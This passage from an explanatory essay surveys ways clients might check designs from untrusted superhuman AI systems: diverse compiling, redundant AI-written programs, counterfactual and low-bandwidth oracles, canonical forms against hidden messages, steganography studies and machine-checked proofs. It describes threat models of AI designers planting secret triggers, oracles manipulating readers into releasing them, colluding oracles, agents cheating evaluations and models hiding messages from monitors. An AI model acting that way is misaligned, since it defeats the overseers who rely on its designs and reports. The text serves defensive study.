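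To fake a match, an attacker would have to corrupt T, or the machine it runs on, so that it added exactly the same hidden code. Wheeler's longer treatment, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), points out that other people can repeat the check, so an attacker would have to corrupt every repetition. No algorithm can decide in general whether two different programs always behave alike, a limit related to Rice's theorem. The method avoids this difficulty by checking only whether two files are identical, which a computer can do quickly.

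The check works only if T translates S correctly, though T can be very slow and can even contain malicious code that doesn't affect that translation. The compiler must also produce the same file every time from the same source, which it won't do if it writes the current time into the file. The client needs the complete source code and a trustworthy machine for the comparison. If the same AI system wrote both compilers, T is no longer an independent check.

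A mismatch can come from an ordinary compiler defect as well as from an attack. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code. A function hidden in that source code, like those in the Underhanded C Contest, would survive both compilations, so somebody still has to read the source.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Two teams writing programs from a page of prose won't produce identical files, so the city can compare only the programs' results. It will miss a fault if both programs give the same wrong answer.

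If two designers each fail on 1 percent of inputs, and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of inputs, or 0.01 percent. More generally, if each fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the probability that both fail is:

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

If each program fails with probability p = 0.01 and their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both fail together about 0.5 percent of the time, which is about fifty times the rate for independent failures. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.11 percent. Correlation matters more when failures are rarer. If each program fails once in a million runs, a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failures about 100,000 times as common as independence predicts.

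Knight and Leveson tested whether people who work separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work together. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more inputs and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

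The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the second failed only on inputs where the first also failed. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved students from both universities, so contact between classmates is unlikely to explain the pattern.

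Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of using several separately written programs, and some of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that the students who wrote its programs had worked too casually and that a more rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

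Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. Some of their programs had failed on the same inputs because of faults that seemed unrelated. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines this pattern further. Knight and Leveson also point out that the UCLA group never published a test of independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), a NASA study of 20 programs, did include one, and again the failures were not independent. Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly, both co-wrote that paper. A better process might still reduce shared failures, but Knight and Leveson knew of no experiment that had shown this.

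They had never claimed that extra programs were useless. Taking a majority vote among three of their programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 in a million to about 40. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about one in a million.

A client also cannot measure independence when the programs must be extremely reliable, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in a trillion runs, and confirming that would take trillions of runs.

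### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of their 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in the next million. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

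The most common mistake was in checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle. Using different programming languages didn't prevent programs from failing together. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both sometimes failed, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

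*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. That share was only 24 percent when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the style of the request made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, so a second program may help least on the cases ordinary tests are most likely to miss.

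It isn't clear whether more capable models will share fewer mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given the models' accuracy.

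Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The results may differ because Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong choices from a short list, while Nogueira and colleagues counted programs that failed the same test, even if their outputs differed. Accurate models may also agree because the few questions they get wrong have an especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key. Most of the models in these studies are weaker than today's best, so the trend for superhuman designers remains unknown.

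Using another AI system to judge the designs can introduce bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family 71 percent correct and a more accurate rival 67 percent.

Agreement between different companies' models can still mislead a reviewer. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to behave. In one case, a person had confirmed that a file correctly treated Java 21 as the current long-term support version. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both claimed that the latest such version was Java 25 and recommended changing the file. Yang and colleagues call this a shared invention, but Java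 25 did become a long-term support version in September 2025, so the AI reviewers may have applied a newer fact to an older file. Either way, their agreement wasn't good evidence that the file had been wrong, and a single case can't show how often this happens.

In the same paper's more informative main experiment, three AI reviewers looked for 1,912 concerns that people had raised about such files. Each found between 1.3 and 3.9 percent, and together they found 6.9 percent. Three independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found about 8 percent, so shared blind spots explain little of the failure. Comparing several reviewers doesn't help much if each one misses nearly everything. AI reviewers do better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite another benchmark in which four tools together found 41.5 percent of the concerns.

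### Agreement by mistake and agreement on purpose

A client can measure how often AI systems make the same mistakes by giving them problems with known answers. This test may not detect deliberate coordination, because systems that intended to hide something could answer those problems honestly and lie only when it mattered. The experiments with separately written programs don't address this, since nobody in them was trying to deceive anyone.

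In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that an oracle, an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions, might shape its answers to serve a hidden aim. As a partial safeguard, he suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agreed.

Requiring the oracles to agree suits questions that have one right answer. Honest oracles asked to design a chip would probably produce different layouts, so the rule would reject them all. The city could instead get a design from one oracle and ask the others narrower questions about it, such as which lines of the program can affect the order of the bids.

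The value of agreement also depends on how many false answers are possible. If the question is whether the program is safe, two dishonest oracles can agree without communicating, by both answering yes. If there are a million possible wrong answers, two dishonest oracles that choose independently will rarely choose the same one. But two copies of one model, or two models that an attacker had corrupted in the same way, might reach the same false answer by the same calculation. Slight differences in code and information may not prevent this, since even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

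Using separate designers should work better against a secret trigger than the missile experiments suggest. The programmers in those experiments failed on the same cases because parts of the problem were hard for all of them, whereas the choice of a secret reference number doesn't depend on what makes sorting hard. If two unconnected designers each planted a random 64-bit trigger, the chance of both choosing the same number would be 1 in 2⁶⁴. Separate designers should help less against faults left behind by training for approval. Designers trained in similar ways may leave similar faults in the places that reviewers neglect, much as the ten papers in Bowkis and colleagues' example share one mistaken assumption.

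### Differences with innocent causes

Designs with no hidden function often disagree too. If the city's specification doesn't cover ties, two programs may order equal bids differently. Suppose this happens on one list in fifty. After 10,000 lists, the city would have 200 harmless disagreements and perhaps one caused by the trigger. Staff who had dismissed the first 200 might well dismiss that one too.

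Rounding causes similar trouble. In a study before the missile experiment, programs that did the same calculation in a different order gave slightly different results, which looked like failures. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers. Even so, four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with rounding they sometimes gave different answers in borderline cases.

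Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from an ambiguous specification. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues used the same specification and found that it didn't settle how programs should represent certain angles. Some programs represented them differently from the reference program, and Ron and colleagues counted the resulting mismatches as failures.

A client can prevent many of these disagreements by making the specification more precise. Each harmless disagreement reveals something the specification left open. To write a rule about ties, for example, the city would have to decide whether a reference number may ever affect the order. But a very detailed specification pushes designers towards the same solution, which makes them less independent. Knight and Leveson made this criticism of the method that Avizienis later recommended.

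### If only one system can produce the design

Everything so far assumes that somebody else can produce the design. If only one superhuman system can, the client could ask another copy of it to derive the design again, but the copy would probably share the first one's weaknesses and any hidden aims.

For some tasks, the client can use a simpler design as a reference. A slow sorting program that the city's engineers fully understand should put the bids in the same order as a fast one that they don't. In Wheeler's check, too, the second compiler can be much slower than the suspect one. If the slow program takes too long to run on every list, the city can run it on a random sample. With a 5 percent sample, a bidder who used the trigger once would have a 5 percent chance of being caught, or about 40 percent if they used it on ten lists.

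A reference design is less useful when many different results would be acceptable. Two proteins that block the same virus may affect patients differently, so testing a simple one reveals little about whether a complicated one has a hidden effect. The hospital could instead use the simpler protein, if it works well enough, and the city could choose a road-repair plan devised by its own staff and accept smaller savings. In both cases, the client gives up some of the benefit of a superhuman designer.

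The client can also re-derive just part of the design. Knight and Leveson expected that most projects could afford to duplicate only their most critical functions. The client could instead choose parts at random after the designer has delivered its work, so that the designer can't know which ones to leave uncorrupted. If people re-derive ten of a design's 1,000 parts, they have a 1 percent chance of including a particular corrupted part. They could also miss a function that arises from how the parts interact, as the damage from the road-repair plan did.

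Finally, engineers may be able to rebuild a design they could never have invented, much as students can work through proofs they couldn't have discovered. If the engineers list every number and step they had to copy without understanding, they will know where something could still be hidden. Reviewers can concentrate on those places if the list is short, but if it covers most of the design, the engineers have copied the design rather than derived it again.

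## What does restricting the form of the output prevent?

A client who can't get a design produced a second time can still restrict the form in which it accepts the design. Such restrictions can limit persuasion or hidden content, but a rule that limits one may do nothing about the other. If the city refuses any program that arrives with a covering note, the designer has less room to persuade the reviewer, but the program can still contain the line that favours one bidder. The city could instead accept only programs that use a fixed set of operations. That leaves less room for hidden content, though a misleading note can still come with the program.

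### An answer that earns a reward only if nobody reads it

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke, 2017) describes two ways to stop an oracle from manipulating its readers. The paper assumes a worst case in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward will give that answer if it can.

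Their counterfactual oracle earns nothing from its readers. Usually the client shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then reads the answer. Occasionally, at random, an erasure event occurs and nobody ever reads the answer. Instead, an automated system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest expectation of F.

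Suppose an erasure event happens once in a hundred questions. In the other 99 cases the oracle gets zero reward whatever its readers do, so it can't gain by influencing them. It does best by predicting what will happen if no one reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the difference with a simulation of 26 fictional companies, whose investors and customers react to the oracle's forecasts. Suppose one company would make a profit of 6 if the oracle published nothing. If the oracle publishes a forecast, the profit becomes 70 percent of that 6 plus 60 percent of the forecast. Publishing 6 therefore produces a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong.

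An ordinary oracle, rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts, would do better to publish a forecast that makes itself true. Here that forecast is 10.5, the solution to x = 4.2 + 0.6x. If the oracle publishes 10.5, the company makes 10.5 and the oracle's record looks perfect, although its forecast has raised the profit by 75 percent. The counterfactual oracle answers 6. In the simulation, a small neural network learned to answer this way from the erased questions alone. Its error on those questions fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed too low because publishing them raised the profits.

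Readers therefore have to remember that the answer describes what would happen if nobody saw it. This is an advantage for warnings. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop being true once somebody acts on them.

In Holtman's own version, people read every answer, but the oracle plans its answers using a model of the world in which they always see a blank screen. The oracle must therefore predict how people behave when the screen is blank, and its records contain no such cases unless some answers are randomly erased. Both versions also have a problem if people who get no answer ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world influenced by the second one's answer.

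### When the answer is a design

The automated system can score a forecast just by looking up a number, but to score a design it has to try the design out while nobody looks at it. A machine could do this for the sorting program by running it on a million lists, checking the order of the bids and then deleting the program. Because no human reviewer would affect the designer's reward, the designer would gain nothing from a reassuring note, and its training would not favour faults that human reviewers miss.

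But the score covers only what the machine measures. On a million random lists, the rigged program would almost certainly score as well as one without the extra line, so including the line would not lower the designer's score. Training would now favour faults that the automated test misses.

Unlike a forecast, a program also runs on the machine that scores it. Armstrong and O'Rourke require a scoring system that the oracle can't manipulate. An oracle can do little to the scoring system with a single number, but a program might find the test lists or alter the recorded score. Given how often AI agents cheated in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, the city would have to isolate the program very carefully from whatever scores it.

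Other designs are harder to score without anyone reading them. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure event occurs. An automated laboratory could perhaps make the hospital's protein and test it on cells without anyone seeing the design, but learning how it affects patients would mean giving them a drug that no doctor had examined. The road-repair plan can't stay unread, because city staff have to read it to carry it out.

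The scheme also assumes that the system is trying to maximise this reward. If an attacker had corrupted it, as researchers did with the models in *Sleeper Agents*, the system might include the flaw even if the new reward didn't favour doing so.

### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, must choose its answer from a list. It can't give a harmful answer because the client has left all such answers off the list. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The client could also estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and allow only shorter ones. A list of 32 answers allows 5 bits, since 2⁵ = 32.

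The oracle's reward for each answer must not depend on anything that happens after later questions. Otherwise the oracle could gain by giving a series of answers that are harmless individually but do damage together.

Using several oracles creates the same problem. Suppose the client is confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but its question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs 10 bits. It could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Reviewers who had approved all 32 possible halves would not have checked the 1,024 combinations, one of which might persuade people to release both oracles. The departments that approved the road-repair plan made a similar mistake. Neither oracle gains by cooperating if the client can confirm the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second. But if people can check only the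 complete answer, each oracle can supply half of the harmful message.

A blueprint can't fit in a few bits. Specifying one of the 20⁷⁵ possible proteins with 75 amino acids takes about 324 bits, or 65 answers of 5 bits each. A forty-line program with 40 characters per line takes 3,200 bits even when compressed to 2 bits per character. A chip with 100 million gates takes far more than 100 million bits. The client could in principle put every possible blueprint on the list, but then it would have to check them all beforehand.

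Some useful questions about designs do have short answers:

- Which of 32 designs that people already understand will run fastest? (5 bits)
- Which of this program's forty lines most needs a careful reading? (6 bits)
- Which of a million lines most needs one? (20 bits)
- Which reference number makes this program put the bids in the wrong order? (64 bits)

The reference number is too long for a 5-bit limit, but nobody needs to read it. A machine could run the program with that number and show people only whether the order was wrong, which is one bit. They wouldn't have to trust the oracle if the machine reported a fault. If it reported none, they would have learned little, since a dishonest oracle could have suggested a harmless number.

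For questions whose answers are harder to verify, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest comparing the oracle's choice with a random one. A client who wants to know which research project will succeed could fund one project of each kind, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The city could likewise build two of the 32 designs. However, an oracle might know that one of the 32 had an accidental weakness, and 5 bits would be enough to select it.

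An oracle that can only answer "yes" or "no" can't argue an engineer out of her doubts, but its answer can still do a lot of damage if people act on it. A false "yes" to "Is this program safe?" could lead them to deploy a million lines of unsafe code.

### Two hundred bits in an honest program

A client that needs a whole design has to use looser restrictions. It can ban free text, including comments and any names the designer makes up, and it can also supply a template so that the designer writes only about what the reviewer has asked. These rules mainly limit persuasion. There is some reason to expect them to work, since the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment lost their lead over trained debaters when they had to write at human length and speed.

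The client can limit hidden content by requiring standard components that people have already examined. It can also convert the design to a canonical form, a single standard way of writing it, so that equivalent versions become identical.

A designer can hide a message in the choice between equivalent versions of a program. A programmer can often put two lines in either order, or write "a is less than b" as "b is greater than a". If a program has 100 places where the designer can choose among four equivalent versions, each choice carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the program can carry 200 bits, enough for three 64-bit reference numbers. There are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, versions of the program, and testing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

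A message hidden in this way has no effect until somebody reads it. But if the designer had seen a bidder's confidential price and the city published the program, a rival who knew the code could learn that price. An AI system that reviewed the program could also, in principle, find instructions there that its human colleagues couldn't see.

Converting the output to a canonical form removes the hidden message without anyone having to find it. The city's own tool rewrites each of the 100 places by a fixed rule, such as putting interchangeable lines in alphabetical order. Each place then has only one possible version, which carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so the capacity falls from 200 bits to zero. If the rules missed ten of the places, 20 bits would remain.

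DNA offers the same kind of choice. Three DNA letters spell each amino acid, and some amino acids, such as glycine and alanine, have four spellings. The DNA for 100 of these could carry a 200-bit message without changing the protein. The hospital could remove the message by using one standard spelling for each amino acid, though this may change how much protein a cell makes. Google DeepMind's protein watermark would survive standard spelling because it lies in the choice of amino acids, and nobody has a rule for picking one standard protein from all those that bind equally well.

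Programs have a similar limit. If a tool could rewrite programs so that two got the same text exactly when they always behave alike, comparing the texts would show whether any two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can decide. The city's rules would probably still allow a choice between two different sorting methods, for example. Logic circuits are easier to standardize. In 1986, Randal Bryant showed that every logic function has exactly one reduced diagram of a certain kind, once the order of its inputs is fixed. But for circuits that multiply, the diagram grows exponentially with the length of the numbers.

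### Why the favoured bidder's line survives

Converting a program to canonical form leaves a concealed function in place, because the tool must preserve everything the program does, including the step that moves one bidder to the front. A program without that step behaves differently on some lists, so it has a different canonical form. The tool may still help the engineers, because an unexplained twenty-digit number is easier to notice once the tool has removed misleading comments and unusual layout.

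To prevent the function altogether, the city needs a format that can't express it. The city could restrict the designer to a small programming language that can't read reference numbers, but the designer could then use an unusual price as the trigger. If the city also removed the ability to read prices, and let the program check only which of two bids is lower, the program could still react to the order in which the bids arrived. Twenty-one bids can arrive in about 5 × 10¹⁹ different orders, which is more than the number of 64-bit reference numbers. This trigger would be much less useful to the bidder, who would need to control the order of the whole list.

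The city could close this gap too by allowing only the neighbour-swapping method, which never returns a list in the wrong order. But the city would then have designed most of the program itself and ruled out the faster methods that might have been its reason for asking an AI system.

### Can current AI systems hide messages in text?

A model has far more choices when it writes an explanation in ordinary language than when it writes a program. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the best methods of hiding data in a language model's text can carry almost as many bits as the text's entropy, which measures how much freedom the model had in choosing its words. If the entropy is one bit per word, a 300-word note could carry about 300 hidden bits. These methods work only if nobody changes the text afterwards.

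Models do much worse when they can hide something only through their choice of words. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether 28 models could answer an everyday question while secretly working on something else in the same text. None of the 83 attempts at a hidden mathematics problem succeeded. On the easier task of hiding a sequence of digits, Claude Opus 4.5 got 92 percent of the digits right in four-digit sequences but never got a whole 16-digit sequence right. It scored higher on average than the two previous Opus models, and developers have since released stronger models, so these results may be out of date.

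A reviewer who looks for known codes can miss a message even when the model isn't especially skilled. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) told three small commercial models to hide short messages in ordinary replies. Of 7,200 replies, 706 contained the message in a pattern that the instructions hadn't specified, and 675 of those came from one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. For one type of code, the original checking program found nothing in Gemini's replies, yet Gemini recovered the message from 331 of 400. The researchers discovered the patterns by studying the replies and may have missed others.

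Using a different AI system as the reviewer didn't reliably reveal the hidden messages. From 158 replies with one of these patterns, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one, although all three knew which type of code to expect. In a smaller test, Claude's score rose from 5 of 72 to 57 of 72 after the researchers explained where to look. Tailor and colleagues and Karpov all asked for hidden messages, so neither study shows that a model would hide one unasked.

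### Traits that pass between models

A hidden signal can pass from one AI model to another through training data. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded paraphrases that were unfaithful or mentioned dolphins. After training on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, another copy of the model named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. The difference was 18 points when the original sentences insulted dolphins.

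This output restriction was strict, since the designer could choose only the wording of content the client had chosen. Even tighter restrictions have failed. Gisler and colleagues describe earlier work by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a preference for owls passed between models through lists of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found such transfer in eight further tasks.

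The threat to a client is narrower than it may appear from these results. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals Gisler and colleagues tried, and both copies came from the same model. Evidence of transfer between different models is mixed, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the effect appears brittle. The risk arises when the client trains a model on the designer's output, for example to produce a cheaper designer or an AI reviewer. A person who reads the paraphrases, or a program that uses the numbers, isn't affected. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also reports a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without making the new model worse at its task.

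### Rewriting the text before anyone uses it

Canonical form works only where people can list the equivalent choices, which nobody can do for English prose. The nearest substitute is to have a different AI system rewrite the text. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* used this method to test whether an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hiding useful information in its written reasoning. Another model paraphrased the reasoning in 10,000 of Claude's solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers then trained one copy of the underlying model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics test, which suggests that the exact wording hadn't carried much useful hidden information.

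Rewriting can fail to remove a message if the change is reversible. Suppose a model signals "yes" with a numbered list and "no" with a bulleted one. A rewriter that always swaps the two kinds of list changes every reply but keeps the signal. Requiring bullets for every list removes the signal. Anthropic therefore gave its rewriter rules for standardising replies and some randomness.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that such a test is hard to interpret either way. Some hidden messages survive paraphrasing. Conversely, a paraphrase may lose honest reasoning steps, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that anything was hidden. They propose to measure who can use the text. One model, the receiver, may know the code, while a trusted model of similar ability, the sentinel, doesn't. If I_rec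 and I_sen are the improvements that each gets from reading the text, the hidden share is:

1 − I_sen / I_rec

The hidden share is 0 if the receiver and the sentinel benefit equally and 1 if only the receiver benefits. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to track coin flips in code words, such as "Sun" for heads. The hidden share was 0.92 when the sentinel didn't know the code words. The researchers then trained a rewriter to reduce this share without changing the receiver's answers. The rewriter nearly eliminated the gap by making the text useful to the sentinel as well, which revealed the information rather than removing it.

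Coin flips are a very simple case. Anwar and colleagues also point out that the measure can miss hidden content whose effects appear only under future conditions. This limitation matters for designs because a function triggered by a secret reference number would have no effect until that number arrived.

Another of their experiments shows that banning certain words may achieve little. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each loan from the summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted. The researchers penalised any mention of nationality, but rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. The model reproduced about 90 percent of the biased decisions, while a fair rule comparing income with expenses would have matched only 70 percent. The sentinel could use the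 tone just as well, so by their measure nothing was hidden. A person who checked the summaries only for forbidden words would still have approved them.

### What the restrictions cost

Restrictions can make the designer perform worse. In an exploratory test, Anthropic found that merely asking a model to divide its reasoning into blocks reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7 percent. Requiring standard components would rule out the AI-designed wireless chips that work better than conventional ones. Requiring a canonical form can also slow a program down, because the canonical version may take longer to run than another version with the same output.

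The harm from losing explanations is harder to estimate. Judging by Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, a ban on comments might barely hinder reviewers of short programs. But a blanket ban would also remove explanations that make checking easier, such as the highlighted routes in the maze experiment. An honest designer may also know about a danger that the client hasn't thought of, such as a program that fails when a price is too large. If the template has no field for such a warning, the designer can't include it.

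The city could add a field for other warnings and limit it to 50 words. This would allow some persuasion again, but the designer couldn't overwhelm an engineer with claims in 50 words. The city could also divide the work between two teams. One would read the designer's full explanation and write tests based on it, and the other would see only the tests and their results before deciding whether to approve the program. The designer could still mislead the first team about what to test, but the second team would not see its arguments.

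The safest fields to include are those a reviewer can check without trusting the designer, such as the list of every line that reads a reference number. The most demanding of these is a formal proof that a computer can check.

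## Can a machine-checked proof show that nothing is hidden?

A proof can cover every input, so it can rule out a trigger that a trillion tests would miss. But a proof establishes only its own statement, so the city also has to work out which statement it needs proved.

### Code that arrives with a proof

In the 1990s, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University worked out how a computer can safely run a program from a supplier it has no reason to trust. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the method to the core of an operating system, and Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), gave a fuller account:

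1. The client publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations a program may perform and what must be true when it starts and finishes.
2. The supplier writes the program and labels each loop with an invariant, a statement that stays true every time the loop repeats.
3. A simple tool goes through the instructions and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof with the program.
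4. The client runs the same tool on the program it received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula. If any step breaks the rules of logic, the client rejects the program.

The client produces the formula itself, so the supplier can't substitute an easier one. After one successful check, the client can run the program as often as it likes without monitoring it for policy violations.

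Necula's main example is a short machine-code program that adds up the numbers in a list. Its proof shows that the program reads only memory it is allowed to read and that, if it finishes, it returns a whole number. The policy doesn't require the right total, so a program that always returned 0 would pass too.

The supplier's intelligence matters much less here than with a human reviewer. The checker ignores comments and covering notes, and nobody has to understand the proof. If someone alters the program or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy. The proof is about the machine code that will run, so a corrupted compiler like Thompson's couldn't insert a forbidden operation without making the check fail. The client can refuse any program that arrives without a proof, so Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle.

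The client still has to trust its policy, the checker, and the tool that produces the formula. Sarma and Hay (2017) warn in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that a powerful AI system could exploit flaws in mathematical software to mislead the people who use it. A superhuman designer might find a mistake in the checker that lets it "prove" something false. But a checker can be small enough for several teams to write their own, and a false proof would then have to pass every team's checker.

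### What a proof of sorting leaves out

Suppose the city demands a proof that the program always returns a list in order of price. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The city therefore adds that the output must contain exactly the bids in the input. For every input list x, the output y must satisfy:

Ordered(y) and SameBids(x, y)

The rigged program fails this requirement, whatever its secret reference number is. But a program that meets the requirement could still send the bids to one of the bidders before returning a correctly sorted list. The proof would remain valid because the formula mentions only the input and the output.

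To rule this out, the specification has to cover what the program does while it runs. Let a be the sequence of everything the program asks the operating system to do, such as opening a file or sending data. The city can then require, for every x:

Ordered(y) and SameBids(x, y) and a = [read x, return y]

A program that sends the bids anywhere now fails, because its list of actions, *a*, would contain an extra action on at least one input. The city lists the permitted actions and the proof has to exclude all others, so the city doesn't need to guess who might receive the data or what might trigger the leak.

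Bids with the same price can still appear in any order. Ten equal bids have 3,628,800 possible orders. If the city publishes the ranking but not the prices, the order of the equal bids could reveal a confidential amount of up to about $3.6 million, to the nearest dollar. The city can prevent this by requiring equal bids to stay in the order in which they arrived, which leaves only one correct output for each input.

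The program could also leak information through its running time. The city could require the number of steps to depend only on the number of bids, but this would exclude many fast sorting methods, and the same number of steps can still take different amounts of time. Many processors begin work they may not need, which affects how long later operations take. In 2018, researchers disclosed that attackers could use these timing differences to read secrets from programs that contained no ordinary bug. A proof that treated the processor as a list of instructions and results would not have represented the timing differences. It would also leave out heat, power use, and the charge that builds up in the Michigan team's analog Trojan.

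### Who writes the proof, and who writes the specification?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to require proofs from advanced AI systems. They argue that no system can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it becomes. People could therefore accept a design from a system they neither understood nor trusted, as long as the design came with a proof of safety. Processors would run only code that had such a proof.

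They divide the work into four tasks: discovering a method, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and expect AI to take over most of the rest.

Until recently, writing the proofs was the bottleneck. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009, its developers announced a proof of its correctness that had taken about 20 person-years. At that rate, it would take about 2,300 person-years to prove that the million lines added to Bun are correct.

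AI has made small proofs much easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The tasks differed between languages, so these rates are not directly comparable. The models are now at least a year old. Most of the tasks were far smaller than a kernel, and the models did not have to write the specifications themselves.

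Proving anything about a trained network is harder, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the proven systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. They hope to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. The FAR.AI talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated tool that analyzed a network that had learned to add, then produced a Python program that did the same thing. Researchers proved in Dafny that the program works for all numbers, including those absent from the training data. The speaker called this a toy example, and people already knew how to specify addition.

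Progress in mathematics has been faster. On Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems, the top AI system, Axiom Prover, is listed with 264 solutions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write it in Lean and check it. If proofs about software become as quick to produce, the main difficulty will be the specification. A famous mathematical problem usually comes with a precise statement, whereas the city began with a page or two of prose.

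### 722 manuscripts

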